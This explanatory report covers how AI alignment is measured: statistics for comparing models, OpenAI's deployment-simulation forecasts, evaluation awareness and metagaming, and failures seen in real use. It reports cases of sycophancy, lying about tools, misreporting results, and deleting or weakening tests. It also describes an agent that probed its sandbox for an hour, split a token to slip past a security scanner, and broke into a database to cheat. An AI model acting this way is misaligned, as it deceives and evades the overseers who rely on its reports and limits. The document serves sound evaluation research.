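| Model A | 84% (2.2) | 66% (2.8) | 75% (2.6) | 18 points (11 to 25) | 9 points (2 to 16) |
| Model B | 80% (2.4) | 75% (2.6) | 74% (2.6) | 5 points (−2 to 12) | 6 points (−1 to 13) |

For model A on tenants' questions, the standard error of the gap is √(2.2² + 2.8²) = 3.6 points, so the 95% interval extends 1.96 times that, or 7 points, either side of the gap. Model A clearly does worse on tenants' questions than on broadband ones. Model B's interval includes both zero and a gap of 12 points, so it may or may not do worse.

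With four intervals, the chance that at least one misses its true value could be as high as 20%. Using 2.5 standard errors in place of 1.96 keeps that chance to about 5%. The interval for Model A's gap for patients then runs from about 0.5 to 17.5 points, so the gap is barely distinguishable from zero.

The housing association should choose between the models by comparing their answers to the same prompts. Suppose that on 20% of the tenants' prompts only B's answer was good, and on 11% only A's was, so B leads by nine points. If we treat the 200 prompts as a simple random sample, the standard error is √[(0.31 − 0.09²)/200], or 3.9 points, and the interval runs from about 1 to 17 points. If the two models had answered different prompts, the standard error would have been 4.5 points and the interval would only just have excluded zero.

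A sample of this size can miss important gaps. With a standard error of about 3.5 points, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about ten points. Detecting a five-point gap as reliably would take four times as many human labels, or 800 prompts from each dataset.

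## Evidence from real use and outside testers

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, but withdrew the update within days because the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. According to OpenAI, the offline tests had looked good, and people seemed to like the new version in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the good results, and it decided to release the update.

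The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. The update's training had included a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A critical essay, *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, attributes the sycophancy to that reward, while OpenAI lists it among several changes that together led to the problem. The trial measured whether users liked the answers, which is much the same standard as the buttons, so it could hardly show that the standard was wrong. The expert testers applied a different standard, and OpenAI has since said that impressions like theirs can block a launch even when the metrics look good.

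### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI now also tries new models on ordinary conversations before it releases them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how this works:

1. Draw recent conversations with the current model at random, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
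3. Have an automated auditing system search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have AI graders count the kinds already on the list. The share of replies they flag is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare.

The list had 20 categories. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or encouraging a user to depend on the model emotionally. The other nine included inventing the results of a tool and falsely claiming to have finished a task or to be working in the background.

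The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They included only chats from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. The results therefore apply better to ordinary consumer chat than to ChatGPT as a whole.

### How accurate the forecasts were

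OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The worst errors were roughly ten times as large.

OpenAI's usual test uses hard prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

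Three of the hard prompts' six wrong predictions were for extremist content. No model had failed on any of those prompts, so they could not predict a change. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the hard prompts seven. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change that much. Over all 27 comparisons, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16.

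An even simpler alternative is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was not significantly more accurate than this assumption (p = 0.66). The simulation's prediction was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. The table shows rates per 100,000 replies for some of these categories.

| Misbehaviour | Simulation's forecast | Previous model's rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
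|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198 | 65 | 207 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 127 | 268 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11 | 35 |
| Hate | 25 | 18 | 39 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 16 | 25 | 16 |

The significance test used a score that depends heavily on common kinds of misbehaviour and on severe underestimates, so the first three rows largely decided the result. The simulation did much better on one of them, lying about tools, and much worse on the other two. Leaving out just invented facts would have given the simulation the better average, so the test does not show which method is better.

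Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation came closer to the actual rate than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Some of this contrast comes from how the categories are grouped, since the old rate is always off by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group and by less in the second. The simulation is still useful in practice because it sometimes predicts a sudden change, which the old rate cannot do.

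OpenAI revised its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, although it describes them as registered in advance. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, it corrected two errors, and both corrections made the comparison harder for the simulation. The simulation's lead over the hard prompts in estimating exact rates was not significant with the first forecasts (p = 0.13), clearly significant with the second (p = 0.006) and barely significant after the corrections (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say the last figure should not count as confirmation.

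### Where the errors came from

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as predicted.

A forecast can go wrong because users send the new model different messages, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model runs. To separate the two, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Users had sent these messages to GPT-5.4, so any remaining difference from real use came from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the large errors. If it had reproduced real conditions perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

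This is encouraging for anyone who wants to test a new model with old prompts. But the users of one GPT-5 model probably resemble the users of the next, and Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same result after a major change in a model's capabilities. Even with the same model, rates often varied more from week to week than between neighbouring releases, although updates to ChatGPT's instructions may explain part of that.

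The auditing system found calculator hacking when the team ran it on a simulation of GPT-5.1. This failure was new with that model, and nobody had been looking for it at the time. This is one example, found in hindsight, and the fault was fairly common.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. Tests that deliberately provoke such rare failures are still necessary.

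### When the forecast and the outcome share a grader

The same AI graders, based on GPT-5 Thinking, produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, so a shared error can make a forecast look perfect. For example, if the graders miss half of all cases, the forecast and the later count may both be 10 per 100,000 when the true rate is 20.

False alarms matter even more when misbehaviour is rare. GPT-5.4's measured rate of unsafe help with self-harm was 3.7 per 100,000 replies. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 27,000 would produce that figure, and about the same figure in the simulation, even if the model never misbehaved.

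OpenAI had validated these graders for the safety reports it publishes with its models, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may still be imperfect. At a rate of 3.7 per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 replies contains only about 26 flagged replies, so people could check for false alarms by reading them all.

Checking for missed cases is much harder. If the grader misses another 4 per 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged replies has only about a 4% chance of containing one. It is better to have people read the replies that a second, deliberately oversensitive grader finds suspicious, along with a random sample of the rest. Evaluators can then weight the results to account for each reply's chance of selection, as in the designs described earlier.

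Human readers may also need evidence beyond what the model writes. For most kinds of misalignment, the graders judge the model's intent by reading its written reasoning. If future models reason less openly, the graders will miss more cases both before and after release, and the forecasts will still match the recorded outcomes.

### Simulating an agent's tools

A chat reply needs only the conversation so far, but an agent may call hundreds of tools whose results depend on files and websites that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

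Williams and colleagues instead used GPT-5.4 to simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. For the simulation, GPT-5.4 used the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the team showed a judge a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. Without the extra information, the judge picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. With all of it, that rose to 49.5%, so the judge did barely better than guessing. However, the judge was also based on GPT-5.4, and a model may overlook oddities that it would produce itself. Having experienced programmers judge the same pairs would be a stronger test.

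The misbehaviour rates are more reassuring. When the team replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4, the rates were close to the real ones. The team used the same method to predict that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

### A public version

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) replaces them with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Seegmiller and Preum used to study shifts in prompts. Volunteers contributed these conversations in 2023 and 2024, and about two thirds have at most two user messages.

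For three GPT-5 models, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts were less accurate with WildChat than with recent private conversations, with average errors of 2.44-fold and 1.75-fold. The WildChat forecasts still identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Single forecasts can be far off, though. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger comparison, covering 95% of forecasts took a margin of about 11-fold either way from the real rate.

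WildChat was least accurate on six categories involving agents and tools, such as lying about tools or about finished work. Its errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories by Sheahan and Carroll's raw measure. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that gap, since the average error over all kinds of misalignment was only 3.6-fold. People in 2023 rarely asked a chatbot to do long jobs with tools, so their conversations are weak evidence of how a model will behave on such jobs.

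Outside testers usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to know what the model believed.

Researchers can also use public conversations to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 Thinking flag any behaviour it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, the automated auditing tool. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of those 11 models in the same order.

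That is surprising, because Petri uses elaborate invented scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour, while WildChat is full of everyday requests, and 3% of the sample is just greetings. Models with more everyday faults may also have more serious ones, or Petri's overall scores may largely reflect everyday faults, such as made-up facts and badly judged refusals. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. If the second is, neither ranking is much evidence about rare, dangerous behaviour.

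They also worry that the judge, which is an OpenAI model, favoured OpenAI's models, since these share policies that it may prefer. Replacing the judge with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. The agreement with Petri, which Anthropic developed, is better evidence against strong favouritism.

### Awareness in tests and in real traffic

Another advantage of replayed conversations is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. They also had AI monitors search the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", their term for any reasoning about how somebody might grade or oversee it.

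| Source of the transcripts | Labelled as an evaluation | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

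GPT-5.2 almost always recognised the standard tests, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Its mistakes on real traffic often involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

OpenAI concludes that models do not seem able to tell simulated traffic from real traffic. The nearly equal rates in the first column fit that conclusion but don't prove it, because the question was whether a conversation looked like a test, not whether it looked like a replay. A model that learnt about deployment simulation might start to look for signs of it.

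The first column, like *EvalDetectBench*, shows only what the model can recognise when asked. The other two show what it wrote while working, where the gap between tests and real use is just as striking. On SWE-Bench, the model never mentioned an alignment test but reasoned about grading or oversight in 29% of runs.

### How models learn to think about the grader

Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness. A model that follows an instruction because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, whether or not it thinks it is being tested. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) traced metagaming back through the training of o3, the model in the anti-scheming study described earlier.

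The researchers studied a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. The share of alignment test runs in which the model said its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage included no alignment tasks. Metagaming increased in both alignment and ability tests. In at least one test, the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain that increase. Thinking about how a task is scored probably helps a model score well, which is what this training rewards.

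The effect of later safety training varied widely between tests. In a task where the model could falsify a log, the share of runs with misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

The first result looks like a success, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learnt to be honest for good reasons or learnt not to write down its thoughts about the grader. They also warn that training a model directly against metagaming might only teach it to hide the habit.

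During training, the model began to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever was overseeing it. People found these terms through extensive manual reading, which would have been difficult for AI monitors. People also checked what the monitors had flagged in real traffic, and confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies and 0.01% of staff coding conversations. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew it was in real use.

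### Which way awareness pushes behaviour

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in long agent tasks where the model runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real situations. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved better whenever they recognised a test.

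The models' results seemed to depend more on what they thought a test measured than on whether they recognised it as a test. Telling them that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation measured changed their results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, a model that thinks a test measures coding skill might ignore a warning in order to finish the job, although it would stop and ask a real user.

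Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 shows the more familiar effect, behaving much better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice used a task that tempts a model to cheat, and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% to 53%). The result fits Hsu and Arnesen's explanation, because the model was told what the test measured as well as that it was a test. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

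The same experiment shows how a hurried human reviewer could overrule a correct verdict from an AI grader. On a larger set of tasks, the grader flagged a few of Fable's runs as cheating. When peralice skimmed them, Fable's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. Closer reading showed that Fable had misreported the numbers in its own code.

Anthropic also uses tools that read its models' internal states to look for awareness of being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI judge concluded that in 43% of transcripts from automated audits, the model had treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a real choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of which way those choices changed, or by how much. Without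 that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the audit makes Mythos look more or less safe than it is.

### Failures that appeared only in use

Some failures appear only when a model works for longer than a test allows. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work on a problem for very long periods. OpenAI let some staff use it under monitoring, and the model misbehaved in ways that none of the existing tests had caught.

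In one case, a model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the public rules of the benchmark it was working on said to submit them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to keep it away from outside systems, and then posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. Their good behaviour had depended partly on a lack of persistence, so a more capable model exposed an existing gap in safety training.

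In another case, a security scanner stopped the model from using a login token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so that the scanner never saw the whole token. Steps like these can look acceptable one at a time, so a judge has to read the whole run to see their combined effect.

OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows each run and can stop it. It then replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. This test is close to in-distribution because the safeguards were built in response to those same incidents. The several weeks of renewed use without a serious breach are more informative,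 although that evidence also depends on the monitoring.

Outsiders can measure some real use as well. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the non-profit research lab Transluce, studied about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Some came from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's staff. Zhang's team read sessions to decide what to look for, then wrote detailed instructions for AI judges with Claude's help. The judges looked for agents that claimed more success than they had achieved or that weakened the checks on their work without permission. One agent deleted a test that it couldn't get to work, then announced that it had converted the set of tests.

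| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling success | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Weakening checks | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The same judges found the behaviour about 20 times as often in one group of sessions as in the other. The users, tasks and models all differed, so the cause is unknown, but neither group's rate would have been a good estimate of the other's. The team took particular care to avoid false alarms in severe cases, so the true rates are more likely to be above these figures than below them.

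### Outsiders inside the company

Researchers who see only public data, or only a finished model, will miss failures like the GitHub incident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes another, in which an OpenAI agent broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. This happened long before the final version of the model existed, so testing that version could not have caught it. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's own monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't examine from outside. It wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

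In November 2026, OpenAI began a first version of this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its six-week pilot, which starts in early December. Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating. They will see some of the tests, many transcripts, and the full reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally.

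The terms limit what the public will learn. OpenAI approves the staff members, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from the report. Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, which outsiders know least about. But Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and it will say which requests OpenAI refused and whether the refusals affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

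Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot is a step towards keeping that promise and not a replacement for it.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has called GPT-6 Astra the most aligned model available from any company. Critics ask what "aligned" means and how anyone could have measured it. They also say Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, which makes a low count of failures less convincing.

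OpenAI writes in *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) that "we cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it." It describes three approaches: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use (which includes deployment simulation), and audits that try to provoke misbehaviour. It also explains where each approach falls short.

Using several methods strengthens OpenAI's case. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test might pass the fixed tests and the audits, but it should do worse in replayed conversations, which models rarely take for tests. Using several methods is less help in answering the critics' point about reasoning, because OpenAI's graders rely on written reasoning to detect several kinds of misalignment, both in tests and in real use. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, its failure rates could fall in both places even if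 its behaviour stayed the same.

Some of Astra's failures would leave evidence outside its reasoning. When it says it has run a test, sent a message or changed a file, a person or a program can check the claim against the records. If those checks also showed fewer false claims than for earlier models on the same tasks, OpenAI's case would be much stronger.
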